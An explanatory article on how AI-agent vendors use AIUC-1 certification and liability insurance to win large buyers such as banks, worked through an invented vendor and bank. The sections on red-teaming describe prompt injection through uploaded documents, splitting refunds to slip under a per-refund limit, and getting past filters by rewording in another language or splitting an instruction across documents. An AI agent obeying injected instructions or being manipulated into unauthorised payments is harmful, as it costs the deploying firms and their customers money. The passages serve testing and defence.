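# Third-party certification of AI products as a sales tool, and how it is bundled with insurance

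## What a large buyer asks before it deploys an AI product

In third-party certification, an outside body states that an AI product, or the company behind it, meets a written standard. AI insurance covers certain losses when the product fails. Companies that sell AI products to banks, airlines and other large organisations increasingly buy both, usually a year at a time, hoping that cautious customers will sign and deploy sooner. Since 2025 some firms have offered the two together. One is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds or changing code, as well as producing text.

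The vendor is the company that builds and sells the product, and the buyer is the organisation that purchases and deploys it. It is easiest to see why a vendor pays for a certificate and an insurance policy from the buyer's side, in the months between a successful trial and a signed contract.

### From pilot to procurement review

In this invented example, Pellworth is a vendor with 25 employees and $4 million in cash whose only product is a customer-support agent. Its prospective buyer, Corran Bank, is an American bank with $60 billion in assets and a slow call centre. For eight weeks, Pellworth's agent drafts replies to customers, and the bank's staff check each reply before sending it. The pilot goes well, and the bank's head of customer service now wants the agent to answer customers directly and refund disputed fees of up to $200 without human approval. The price is $400,000 a year.

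The deal then enters procurement review, in which the buyer checks security, legal and risk issues before signing, and it is still under review three months later.

Corran has reasons to be slow. Three bank regulators state in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) that using an outside company does not diminish a bank's responsibility for the work. If Pellworth's agent misleads a customer, Corran is as responsible as if a call-centre clerk had done it. The regulators proposed a less detailed replacement in September 2026. In *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster still expects banks to remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated activities, and warns financial technology companies not to count on gentler scrutiny. The comment period runs to December 16, according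 to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance remains in force for now.

Three groups inside Corran can each stop the sale. The security team wants to know what Pellworth can reach in the bank's systems, how it encrypts data, and what its last penetration test found. The lawyers negotiate the contract. The National Law Review lists seventeen matters that a bank may consider in those negotiations under the 2023 guidance, including audit rights, subcontractors, insurance, and limits on liability. For higher-risk activities, the board of directors should also know about the contract and approve it where appropriate.

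The risk team has the hardest job because it has the least guidance. Banks have long had official guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty quantitative model. When regulators rewrote it in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers now have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Corran's risk officer can look up how to validate a credit-scoring model but has no equivalent guidance for Pellworth's agent.

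Pellworth is a young company, which makes all this worse. The 2023 guidance covers vendors that lack a long operating history or will not share what the bank asks for. In those cases, the bank should record what it could not find out, and it might seek other information, add its own controls, or consider a different vendor. Pellworth wants to supply that other information before the bank looks elsewhere.

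Reviewers also have a reason to delay. If the AI agent works, the head of customer service gets the credit, but if it fails, the reviewers can be blamed because they signed the form. In PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses*, Ranil Boteju, chief data and analytics officer at Lloyds Bank, describes a period of 12 to 18 months when the bank worried about AI systems making things up. Lloyds decided to keep generative AI away from customers until it trusted the safeguards, and started with back-office work or kept a person watching.

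### A failure with a bill attached

A small dispute with Air Canada comes up often in discussions of AI liability. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied for the reduced fare within the week, and tried for months to get the money back, without success. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

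Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for the website, and that customers did not have to check one page of it against another. He also found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money.

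The bill came to C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

The discount was real, and the chatbot was wrong only about when a customer could claim it, though people often retell the case as one of a generative AI system inventing a discount. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case is therefore weak evidence about how modern agents fail, and a small-claims ruling from British Columbia binds no American court. It is useful to Corran's lawyers for a narrower reason, as an example of a company that paid because its automated system told a customer the wrong policy.

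A bank worries that an AI agent will repeat one mistake with thousands of customers, where a confused clerk would mislead a few dozen before a supervisor noticed. Suppose Pellworth's agent misreads a policy and promises a $150 refund to 6,000 customers who are not due one. Corran decides to honour the promises, which costs $900,000, and spends another $300,000 on lawyers and on finding the affected conversations, for a total of $1.2 million.

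### Two questions

Most of what Corran's reviewers ask comes down to two things. Has anyone independent checked this product? And who pays if it fails?

AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, pitches the company in almost these terms. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview by Orrick, a law firm that has AIUC as a client, Kvist describes a certificate and an insurance product as the two things that sit between an agent's maker and its customers. Kvist says the issue is sharper for agents because older software only helped someone else do the work, whereas a vendor that offers to do the work itself raises the question of "who's going to take the responsibility". Kvist has a commercial interest in this description, but it fits Corran's predicament well enough.

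Audits, certification, insurance and warranties all bear on a large buyer's questions, but sales material tends to blur the differences between them. In an audit, an outside examiner gathers evidence about how a company or product works and reports the findings. Certification is an outside body's statement that a product or organisation meets a written standard, usually after an audit. Insurance is an insurer's promise to pay for specified losses in return for a premium. A warranty is the vendor's promise about its product, with a remedy if the product falls short.

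### Who has checked it: the older answers

Corran's security team starts with a questionnaire, often hundreds of rows long, on topics such as passwords, backups and staff vetting. Pellworth fills it in, and nobody independent checks the answers. The questionnaire is useful mainly because a false answer can be used against a vendor in court.

The buyer next asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls under criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, has published one on its security controls as of August 1, 2025 (*2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, 2025). Buyers prefer a Type 2 report, which also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

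Either report can cover five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the vendor chooses whether to include the others (Fitzgerald, 2026, *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes information completely and accurately, is the category closest to whether an agent gives right answers. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, has a Type 2 report that covers security, availability and confidentiality but not processing integrity. Including processing integrity would be of limited help, because the accountant tests controls against the vendor's own service commitments. If Pellworth has never committed to an error rate, the accountant has none to test.

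The AICPA has drafted new SOC 2 criteria that add "points of focus" on model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments close on January 15, 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, so they don't help a sale that is stalled now. Points of focus guide the auditor, but a company need not satisfy each one. Fitzgerald, whose employer sells SOC 2 software, adds that guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being developed.

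The quality of SOC reports is also a problem. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) has discussed technology companies that promise "fast and easy" SOC reports. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has been pointing the accountants who review other firms' work to the risks of rising SOC 2 volumes. A careful buyer checks who signed the report and what it covers, and the 2023 bank guidance explicitly suggests checking what it covers.

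ISO/IEC 42001 sounds like a better fit, since it is an international standard about AI. It sets requirements for the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs its AI, which together are called an AI management system. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the two stages of the audit from the auditor's side. Stage 1 takes a day or two and mainly reviews documents covering the scope, the policies and the method for assessing risks. Stage 2 usually follows four to twelve weeks later, takes from three days to more than nine, and tests whether the company does what its documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year that often relies on sampling.

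Pellworth could pass all this with an agent that gets refund policies wrong. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The certificate still has some value, because a company with a process for finding and fixing errors probably makes fewer of them. But Corran's risk officer wanted to know about this agent and these customers. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is one attempt to certify the agent itself. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC in October 2026 on an assurance certification for AI systems.

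### Who pays: indemnities, caps and the vendor's bank account

Buyers and vendors have traditionally settled the second question in the contract. Corran's lawyers ask for an indemnity, a promise by Pellworth to reimburse the bank for losses that the agent causes. Pellworth's lawyers agree but cap its liability, commonly at the previous twelve months' fees, which here are $400,000. If the refund mistake costs $1.2 million, Corran still bears $800,000, even if the indemnity applies to the whole loss.

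Corran can push for a higher cap, say $5 million. But Pellworth has only $4 million, which it needs for salaries, and several customers might make the same complaint in the same week because they all run the same agent. Above a certain amount, Pellworth could not pay what it had promised. This is why the 2023 guidance has banks look at a vendor's financial condition, including its access to funds and any pending litigation. A large software company can pay claims from its own funds, but most start-ups cannot, however good their product is.

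### What an insurance policy adds

Insurance lets Pellworth rely on an insurer's larger balance sheet to cover losses for a year. The premium is the price of the policy, say $60,000. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, say $2 million. The retention is the part of a loss that the insured (here Pellworth) pays before the insurer does, say $100,000. An exclusion is something the policy does not cover.

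Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. Liability insurance covers claims that others make against the insured, such as the one Corran would have against Pellworth after the refund mistake. Pellworth would need other cover for its own losses, such as the cost of repairing the agent or the income it would lose if Corran cancelled.

Liability insurance pays only for what the insured party is legally liable for, so the contract's cap on liability matters as much as the policy. The figures below assume the $1.2 million loss, an indemnity that covers it, and an insurer that accepts the claim.

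| Cap in the contract | Policy? | Pellworth pays | Insurer pays | Corran bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | No | $400,000 | – | $800,000 |
| $400,000 | Yes | $100,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| $2 million | No | $1.2 million, if it still has it | – | Whatever Pellworth cannot pay |
| $2 million | Yes | $100,000 | $1.1 million | Nothing |

With the low cap, the policy protects Pellworth, and the bank gains only more certainty of collecting the $400,000. A vendor that advertises a $2 million policy while keeping a $400,000 cap is offering much less than it seems to. Raising the cap may not fix this, because many liability policies exclude obligations that the insured took on purely by contract, so Corran's lawyers have to read the contract and the policy together.

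They also have to ask which insurance policy would cover the loss. Pellworth may already hold several, but a wrong answer from an agent doesn't fit neatly under any of them. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that cyber insurance typically covers security incidents and data breaches, and misstating refund terms is neither. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a technology service, is closer, but much of its wording predates language models and some insurers are adding AI exclusions. Possible cover under an older policy that doesn't mention AI is called silent AI cover, and the insurer and the policyholder may discover only after a loss that they read the policy differently.

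Affirmative AI insurance, which expressly covers failures of an AI system, removes some of that doubt but has its own conditions. Armilla, a start-up that offers such policies through Lloyd's of London, said its policy would have paid for Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed below expectations, according to PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*. One wrong answer might not meet that condition. Someone would first have to establish how well the chatbot was supposed to perform, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was.

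Insurance policies usually run for a year, while Corran may want a three-year contract, and an insurer can add an exclusion or lower a limit at each renewal. Many professional liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a mistake made in March but discovered the next February may be covered by a different policy or by none. Corran's lawyers therefore ask Pellworth to promise to keep the insurance in place for the life of the contract and to send new proof of it every year.

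## How an AI product is tested and certified

Corran's risk officer wants evidence about this particular agent, so Pellworth applies for a certificate under AIUC-1. The full July 15, 2026 release of the standard is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed that month with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The release has 51 requirements in force across six domains, and AIUC labels each one with a letter for its domain and a number.

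| Letter | Domain | Requirements in force, July 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| B | Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| C | Safety | 12 | Block harmful or off-topic answers |
| D | Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unauthorised actions |
| E | Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for when the agent fails |
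| F | Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons |

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so any count of its items needs a date. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items for the January 2026 version. The two new items appear to be A008, on passwords and other secrets, and B010, on the security of code that an agent writes.

### Who does what

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The audit firms check whether the vendor has the policies and safeguards it claims. AIUC described this as the current model in its July filing, and the auditors' own pages match this description. When Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, it described its part as collecting evidence, reporting on it and guiding clients through certification. BSI, a British firm, calls its part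 the "Operational Controls Audit" in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and says it covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced full accreditation in November.

Vendors' announcements can make it unclear who does what. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced a certification "conducted by Schellman". A buyer could easily conclude that Schellman attacked the agent to see whether it would break, but AIUC does that testing. Some critics see a conflict of interest in AIUC having this role in certification while also arranging insurance. The AICPA partnership that Bramwell reported could change how the work is divided.

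### From scoping to certificate

Pellworth starts with scoping, which means settling what the certificate will cover. AIUC decides which requirements apply based on what the agent can do, how the vendor built it and where it will run. For example, B010 shouldn't apply to Pellworth's agent because it doesn't write software.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Pellworth could probably pass more easily if it submitted its agent with the refund tool switched off. The certificate would be accurate but nearly useless to Corran, which wants the agent specifically to pay refunds, so Pellworth leaves the tool on.

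It also has to decide about the optional requirements. In its filing, AIUC lists several, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring outputs across risk categories (C008) and giving users a way to pause or redirect the agent (C009). A bank's risk team might have assumed that these were required.

Pellworth then does a gap analysis, comparing its current practices with the requirements. Its encryption and logging meet them. But it has no written plan for responding when its AI invents an answer that costs customers money, which E003 requires, and no specific person is responsible for approving a change of model, which E004 requires. Closing gaps like these mostly means writing procedures down and assigning responsibility for them, though some gaps need engineering.

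The auditor then collects evidence. According to Sensiba, an accredited auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. If Pellworth's policy limits refunds to $200, the auditor can look for the limit in the code and check the logs for blocked attempts to exceed it.

AIUC's technical tests are a form of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Schellman describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. Many such tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or an uploaded bank statement, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its operator.

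AIUC's filing includes a hypothetical example about unauthorised refunds. The vendor restricts the agent to approved tools (D003.1), limits the rate or value of its transactions (D003.2) and logs every tool use (D003.3). A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job (D004.1).

Suppose AIUC's tester poses as a Corran customer with a $900 complaint and asks for five refunds of $180. Each refund is under the $200 limit, so the agent pays all five. Pellworth could add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it not to split refunds. That would be quick, but a persuasive customer might talk the agent out of it. Pellworth could instead cap the total paid to each customer per month in the payment software, where the agent cannot override it. Pellworth chooses the cap, and when AIUC runs the test again, only one refund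 is paid.

Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is only a supplemental control in AIUC's example, so an agent can earn the certificate even if it pays refunds without a person's approval. Corran's head of customer service wants this arrangement, but the risk team is nervous about it.

Sensiba explains that after the repairs, the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Schellman said in 2026 that the process takes four to eight weeks, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, an undated page from a certified vendor of customer-service agents, gives four to ten. Both companies have a reason to make certification sound quick, and a vendor with large gaps should expect it to take at least as long as the upper estimates. Public prices are hard to find, so Pellworth has to ask for quotes. It should also budget for its own engineers' time, which is a significant expense for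 a company of 25 people.

### The rest of the year

The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months. If AIUC issues Pellworth's certificate on March 1, new tests are due by the start of June, September and December, and a full audit is due for renewal the following March.

The quarterly tests don't repeat the audit. An auditor who checked in February that only four employees could change the agent's instructions will not normally check again until renewal, even if Pellworth hires 30 people in the meantime. The test results are newer than the certificate, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

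AIUC-1 is revised every quarter, so two vendors can both truthfully say they hold it after meeting different requirements. A vendor certified against the July 2026 version had to meet requirement A008, which was not in the January version. When Pellworth renews, it may face requirements that did not exist when it first applied.

### What counts as a pass

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, such as a description of a refund policy that does not exist. D001 requires Pellworth to have safeguards against hallucinations, such as checking answers against source documents. Under D002, it must also appoint outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months.

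The details of D002 mostly cover how to carry out the testing. Pellworth should choose assessors with relevant skills and keep a record of their qualifications and independence. It should define the scope and method of the tests, and document the results, the fixes and how long the fixes took. The July text sets no maximum hallucination rate and no pass mark for any of the other outside tests.

Pellworth also influences what the assessors look for. The scope of the tests follows from a risk taxonomy, the vendor's own list of what could go wrong and how serious each failure would be (C001). The vendor grades severity according to its own circumstances and tolerance for risk. If Pellworth treats a misquoted refund deadline as a minor error, the assessors may ask only a few questions about refund deadlines, even though a single misquoted deadline could cost Corran $1.2 million.

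Under the published requirements, a support agent that answers 1 question in 50 wrongly and one that answers 1 in 1,000 wrongly could both be certified, provided that their makers arranged the tests, recorded the results and dealt with the findings. AIUC reviews the materials before it issues a certificate and may well refuse an agent that performs terribly, but a buyer cannot work out an agent's error rate from the fact that it is certified.

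A single pass mark is probably wrong for a standard that covers all agents, because an error rate that is harmless in an agent recommending films would be unacceptable in one advising on drug doses. It is better to set a threshold for each use and show it to the buyer. In AIUC's refund example, the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the retest and the remaining risk, and the bank decides whether that risk is tolerable. Corran should ask Pellworth for this kind of report, since the certificate alone doesn't state the threshold.

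The 2026 additions for coding agents cover the handling of credentials and the security of generated code. Under A008, a vendor should detect passwords and access keys that users paste into the agent, keep them out of generated code, and securely store any credentials the agent needs. Under B010, the vendor should steer the agent towards safe practices, such as using established login software instead of writing its own. The vendor should also reduce the risk from packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download and build on. One suggested safeguard is to check that a package exists before adding it to the code, because models sometimes make up package names, and an attacker can register a made-up name and put malicious software behind it.

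These requirements are sensible, but the suggested ways of meeting them vary widely in strength. For example, AIUC says a vendor could keep secrets out of generated code by instructing the model not to write them there, or by scanning every file and blocking any that contains one. The instruction works only when the model follows it, while the scan catches a recognisable key even when the model doesn't. A buyer of a coding agent should find out which method the vendor chose.

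Neither A008 nor B010 includes an outside test of its own. In its filing, AIUC lists six requirements under external evaluation:

- resistance to attack (B001)
- harmful outputs (C010)
- off-topic outputs (C011)
- risks specific to the agent or its customers (C012)
- hallucinations (D002)
- use of tools (D004)

For the other 45, the evidence comes mainly from the vendor's documents, systems and internal tests, with an auditor checking it.

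For some requirements, a document from another company may be enough. F002 covers catastrophic misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the main evidence for it is test results from the developer of the underlying model. F001 works the same way for cyberattacks. Pellworth built its agent on another company's model, so it can submit that developer's results. It would be unreasonable to make a 25-person support company run its own bioweapons tests, but the developer's results describe the model before Pellworth added its instructions, tools and data. For copyright (A007), Pellworth may also rely mainly on its model provider's protections, such as a promise to cover infringement claims.

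Zeltser warns buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, where documentation alone can satisfy a requirement. For the July release, the warning applies more to society than to safety, because safety now includes three of the six outside tests.

### What the red-teaming figures are worth

AIUC's founders have reported failure rates of up to 25% on some attacks, and say that repairs often cut those rates by about 90%. If these figures are right, the tests find real problems and vendors fix many of them, which is more than a questionnaire would have achieved.

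It is much weaker evidence that a repaired agent is safe. The "up to 25%" figure is the top of a range for some attacks, so it doesn't show how a typical agent does on a typical test. A 90% cut from 25% also leaves an attack that works 2.5% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, 25 tries would give a 47% chance of at least one success, and 100 tries would give 92%.

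An agent that resists a trick once will often resist it again, so real attempts are not independent. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a compliance guide for users of a coding agent, reports that attack success rose from 57% to 80% when attackers had 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, so my simple calculation above overstates the risk.

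 23 percentage points is still a large rise, and a test that tries each attack once would miss it.

Attackers also adapt to defences. Suppose AIUC finds that Pellworth's agent obeys instructions hidden in uploaded bank statements. Pellworth builds a filter from the examples AIUC found, AIUC retests with similar ones, and the failure rate drops by 90%. A real attacker blocked by the filter will try other versions, such as writing the instruction in Welsh or splitting it between two documents, until one gets through. Attackers who study a defence can often beat it if its makers tuned it to a fixed set of tests. Some of the 90% drop may therefore come from fitting the filter to AIUC's tests and not protect against real attackers.

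A retest would be more convincing if people who know how the defence works wrote new attacks after the repair, and if the published results included how many attempts they had. Quarterly testing helps if the scenarios change each time, but much less if they are roughly the same ones the vendor has already fixed its product to handle.

The figures are also limited to attacks, but much of what worries Corran involves no attacker. An agent could resist every attack in AIUC's collection and still make the $1.2 million refund mistake.

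### What the certificate covers

AIUC-1 certifies a specific agent, but buyers can easily assume it covers more. A vendor with five agents may have certified only one, even if the certificate does show that the organisation "takes AI governance seriously", as CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says. Zeltser tells buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to be suspicious of a scope as vague as "the agent".

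The model version is the part most likely to change. Suppose Pellworth gets its certificate on March 1 and moves to a newer model on March 20. The new model is better on average but more likely to follow instructions it finds in documents, so an attack that failed in February now works. E004 requires a named person at Pellworth to approve the change, and C002 requires Pellworth to test the new version before releasing it. E004 also requires approval for major changes to the agent's instructions or safeguards, and for other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in its results on Pellworth's own evaluations.

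Both checks are useful, but Pellworth's own staff carry them out. The next outside test may not happen until the end of May, in which case Corran would rely for ten weeks on a certificate based on outside tests of a different model.

A customer's configuration causes a similar problem on the first day. AIUC tested the agent with the documents and tools that Pellworth supplied. Corran then gives the agent the bank's fee policy, which is 90 pages long and contradicts itself in two places. Corran also connects the agent to its payment system and rewrites some of the instructions to suit the bank's tone. The certificate is still valid, but nobody outside Corran and Pellworth has tested the agent in this configuration.

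AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certifications do not by themselves show that a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use of AI. It said that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot show this either.

### Certifying one deployment

For high-risk uses, AIUC recommends "deployment-specific assurance", an independent assessment of one configured system in the place where it will work. AIUC distinguishes this from certification, which ordinarily shows only that something meets written criteria. At the end of the assessment, the reviewers state in writing what they examined, what they found and which risks remain.

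Corran's version would name the model version, the instructions, the fee policy and the refund tool. It would also set out an "operating envelope", AIUC's term for the limits within which the bank has approved the agent. The agent may discuss fees with existing customers and refund up to $200, and must pass anything else to a clerk. The reviewers would test it on Corran's actual fee policy, including the two contradictions. Someone at the bank would then accept the remaining risks by name, perhaps on condition that a clerk checks a sample of refunds every week.

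The document would also list the events that require another review. AIUC suggests many, including a new model, new data sources, new permissions, a different group of customers and a serious incident. Corran does not have to repeat every test each time. If it raises the refund limit to $500, the reviewers can retest the refund controls and skip the encryption if they can show that the change did not affect it.

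The bank's own staff can do the reviews if they are independent of the people who built and run the system. AIUC suggests outside assessors where the bank lacks the skill, independence or access to evidence. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but its advice is still fairly credible because it tells banks not to rely on the kind of certificate that AIUC sells to vendors.

The drawback of a deployment review is the time it takes, because each bank needs its own. Pellworth wanted a certificate partly because it could show the same one to every buyer. The certificate can still shorten the review if Corran accepts its evidence on things that are the same for every customer, such as how Pellworth separates their data. Corran's reviewers can then concentrate on the fee policy and the refund tool, where the bank's own arrangements matter most.

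### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

Some vendors will hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as well, or instead, and the two can look alike on a sales page.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An identified agent | An organisation's system for managing AI |
| Outside tests of the agent | At least every three months | Not the purpose of the audit |
| Who accredits the auditors | AIUC | Accreditation bodies separate from the certifier |
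| Who decides on the certificate | AIUC, after an auditor reports | The certification body |
| Valid for | 12 months | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |

The row on who decides reflects a structural difference between the schemes. NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, uses its *F 456 Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to vet certifiers of AI management systems. The checklist makes each certifier responsible for its own decisions to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. Under AIUC-1, Schellman can examine Pellworth's evidence and write the report, but AIUC makes the decision.

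Zeltser recommends checking for both certificates. Schellman, which sells audits for both, also presents them as complementary. For Corran, AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the risk officer's question, because someone outside Pellworth has tried to make the agent misbehave.

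## How the annual policy is written, priced and layered on the certificate

Pellworth now has a certificate for its refund agent, but Corran's lawyers still want to know who would pay if the agent made the $1.2 million mistake, so Pellworth shops for an insurance policy. The firm that sells the policy will probably not be the firm whose money pays the claims.

### From vendor to carrier

The carrier is the insurer whose capital pays claims. Few carriers have staff who can judge an AI agent, so some delegate to a managing general agent (MGA), a specialist firm that selects risks, prices them and issues policies on the carrier's behalf. Lloyd's of London calls a firm with this authority a "coverholder". *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes Armilla as both an MGA and a coverholder.

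AIUC's founders chose the same arrangement. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that AIUC would become an MGA and that established insurers would put up the capital. Those insurers would pay AIUC partly based on their profit from the policies. Dattani said AIUC wasn't building its own balance sheet because large insurers can spread AI losses across many unrelated risks, which makes their capital cheaper.

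AIUC reads Pellworth's application and audit report, decides whether to offer cover, and sets the terms within limits agreed with the carrier. If Pellworth accepts, AIUC "binds" the policy, which commits the carrier to it. Pellworth pays its $60,000 premium. AIUC keeps a commission, and the carrier receives the rest and must pay any covered claims.

The certificate covers only some of what an underwriter needs to know. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists many other questions, including whether the agent deals with customers, whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and whether the person responsible for AI risk can explain the main safeguards. The report, whose contributors include AIUC staff, insurers and academics, compares two certified agents, one that trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both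 might use the same model and safeguards, but a failure at the brokerage could cost far more.

It is harder to say who would handle a claim. Some carriers decide every claim themselves, while others let the MGA settle claims up to a certain amount or hire a specialist firm. The agreement between the carrier and the MGA determines this, and buyers rarely see it. On the podcast, AIUC's founders explained who would hold the capital but not who would decide claims. Corran should ask, because if the refund mistake happens, the bank will want to know whose approval it is waiting for.

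### The ElevenLabs policy

The best-known policy of this kind belongs to ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and a platform for building agents that talk to customers. On February 11, 2026, the company announced that it was the first with active insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate (ElevenLabs, 2026). Its customers had deployed more than three million voice agents on the platform.

| Term | Public information |
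|---|---|
| Insured | Not stated, though the announcement implies ElevenLabs |
| Perils (the causes of loss covered) | Hallucinations that cause financial loss, data leakage, unauthorised advice |
| Testing | 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories |
| Carrier | "Leading insurers", without names |
| Limit, retention and premium | Undisclosed |
| Exclusions and full wording | Undisclosed |

The list of perils comes from TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, so it is only a rough guide to the contract. According to the summary, companies name their top three to five risks and buy cover for those. Two vendors could therefore both advertise AIUC-backed insurance when only one has cover for data leakage.

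ElevenLabs also quotes Kvist on hallucinations, unauthorised actions, data leakage and security vulnerabilities as risks that the certification addresses. Kvist was not listing the perils that the policy insures.

The carrier's identity is also uncertain. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says media reports have named the specialist insurer Beazley as one of AIUC's partners. Mindgard doesn't identify the reports, so this is only a lead to check with AIUC.

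It is also unclear how far the policy covers customers' own agents. The 5,835 tests average about 417 per risk category, which is substantial for one product but cannot have covered three million configurations. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", and that one customer's property-enquiry agent went through its own certification in four weeks. This suggests that the platform's certificate does not extend to everything customers build on it.

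Press reports disagree about whether ElevenLabs' insurance covers the actions of agents deployed by its customers. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says it does. Shapiro's *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, written with help from ChatGPT, says customers become eligible for cover when their own deployments earn a certificate. Both articles draw on the ElevenLabs announcement, which doesn't settle the point. A company that has built an agent on the platform would need to check how the policy defines a covered agent.

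The missing exclusions could matter as much as the perils. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by the underlying foundation model, including its hallucinations, because one faulty model could produce claims from many insured companies at once. The paper's lead author works for AIUC, which markets cover for hallucinations.

Suppose Pellworth's policy covers hallucinations but has this exclusion. If the agent invents a refund rule, the claim depends on whether the underlying model made the rule up unprompted or Pellworth's documents and instructions caused the error. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators could run the same prompts on the underlying model alone and check the records of what the agent looked up. They concede that the exclusion is effectively unenforceable without good logs. It isn't public whether AIUC's policies contain it, and I would want to know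 before relying on a sales page that lists hallucinations as covered.

### Who is insured, and who can claim

Lovable (2026), whose AI agent builds software from a written description, announced its AIUC-1 certificate on July 22, 2026. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reported that customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London. If that were true of every certified agent, Corran would be covered as soon as it started using Pellworth's, even if nobody had bought a policy.

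Remarks by AIUC's founders, however, imply that not every certificate comes with a policy. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist said that the companies that want certificates "overlap a lot" with those that want insurance, and that customers typically buy a policy for a yearly fee. Dattani thought that almost any valuable AI product needs outside testing, but that some low-risk ones, such as a tool for producing media copy, can do without insurance.

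Other descriptions match the founders'. Mindgard says that companies may buy the insurance after certification. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, says that a certified vendor "can bind" cover. In a post to Lovable's users, Gustafsson said that the certificate gave them "proof, not just promises" about security, which is a claim about evidence, not insurance. Lovable may have bought a policy too, but The Next Web doesn't cite one. A reference to Lloyd's doesn't identify the carrier, because Lloyd's is a marketplace where many separate syndicates take on risks.

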